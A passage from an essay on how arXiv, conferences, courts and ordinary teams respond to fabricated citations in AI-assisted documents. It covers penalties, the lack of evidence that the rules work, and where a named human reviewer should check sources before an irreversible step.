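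### Punishing the author afterwards

Penalties require little work from an institution, since it doesn't have to check every submission, and they give authors a reason to check their own work. Grove reports in *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'* that arXiv justifies a severe penalty on the grounds that if a paper contains unchecked AI output, nothing else in it can be trusted.

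That inference is reasonable when a paper contains a leftover message from a chatbot, because it suggests that nobody read the text. It is weaker when one reference out of 40 is false. Jessica (2026), in *machine learning research is not serious research*, describes a dispute over at least 53 papers with invented references, all accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. Researchers disagree about whether the conference should retract such papers or let the authors correct them, and about how much a false reference reveals about the rest of the work. A sensible compromise would be to check the whole paper for other errors first, and allow a correction if the error is isolated.

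Penalties work only if authors expect to be caught. Suppose an unchecked reference list has a one in 20 chance of containing an invented reference, and the institution catches half of the lists that do. An author who never checks will be caught about once in every 40 papers, and may decide to take the risk. A harsher penalty could compensate, but arXiv requires incontrovertible evidence, which limits its ban to the clearest cases. This protects innocent authors, and probably also careless ones who delete the chatbot's messages before submitting. Similar errors in court can lead to anything from a warning to a suspension, according to Legal Reader, so lawyers may bet on a mild response.

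Penalties can be especially hard on people without lawyers, who accounted for 21 of the 38 British decisions Lee had counted, compared with 10 for lawyers. Prince's *AI and the evolving risks to justice* reports a remark by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, that people used to turn first to a lawyer but now turn to ChatGPT or Copilot. People without lawyers may not know that free databases of judgments exist. A regulator can't discipline them, but a court can throw out their case, which may harm them far more than a £2,000 fine would harm a law firm.

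Courts can reply that they already make allowances for people without lawyers. The English guidance tells judges to ask them what checks they have made and to explain that they are responsible for what they submit. The Civil Justice Council's final report also calls for urgent guidance for them and proposes new court instructions that would apply to them as well as to lawyers, according to Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026). But these allowances don't compensate the opponent, who still has to search for cases that don't exist. A court could reduce the harm to both sides, at its own expense, by checking that citations exist when a person without a lawyer files a document, and returning it for correction if any don't, before the opponent has to respond.

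### No evidence yet that the rules work

There is no good evidence that any of these rules has reduced fabrication. None of the rulings, policies and reports described here compares how often fabrication occurred before and after a rule took effect.

The High Court concluded that guidance alone was "insufficient", because lawyers had continued to cite invented cases despite ample guidance. That is a reasonable judgement, but it doesn't show how many lawyers had followed the guidance. The rising number of American cases doesn't show that the rules there have failed, because more lawyers are using generative AI. Their share rose from 14% in 2024 to 26% in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters figures cited by Prince, so cases could increase even if each user became more careful.

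American courts could provide a fairly good test. Some judges require certificates and others don't, so where a court assigns cases at random, researchers could compare the filings each group of judges receives. They would have to check the citations themselves, because a judge who requires a certificate may also look harder for false citations. Conferences could run a simpler test by asking half of their authors, chosen at random, to attach the passage that supports each important claim.

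### Placing a review stage in an ordinary team

Without evidence that favours one design, a team should combine the parts that make checking easiest. Unlike a court or conference, a team can ask the author for notes and sources before anyone outside sees the work.

The final check belongs just before the step the team can't undo. In an office, this is usually sending a letter, filing a form or approving a payment. In a newsroom, it is publication, because a later correction won't reach everyone who read the error. For a software team, that step may come much earlier than the release, when a programmer or an AI agent installs a package, so a person should confirm the package's name and publisher first.

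The final check must also come after the last edit. A quick early search for the cited sources is still worthwhile, so that nobody spends a day improving a paragraph based on a paper that doesn't exist. ACL's late search protected its published record, but reviewers had already assessed the papers by then.

One named person should be responsible for the check and have the authority to stop the document. Otherwise each colleague can assume that another has done it. The law centre in *Ayinde* had not been checking its barristers' citations, and its chief executive has since told staff to check them all. The named person also needs enough time. At ten minutes each, 40 references take nearly seven hours, so a manager who allows half an hour is asking that person to sign off references they haven't had time to check.

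The record should identify the version of the document and list each detail with the source the checker opened, the supporting passage, and the result. Legal Reader recommends that lawyers keep such a trail so that they can show their diligence if someone challenges them. A manager can also pick a few entries at random and look for the recorded passages, which wouldn't be possible if the checker had only marked a box "checked".
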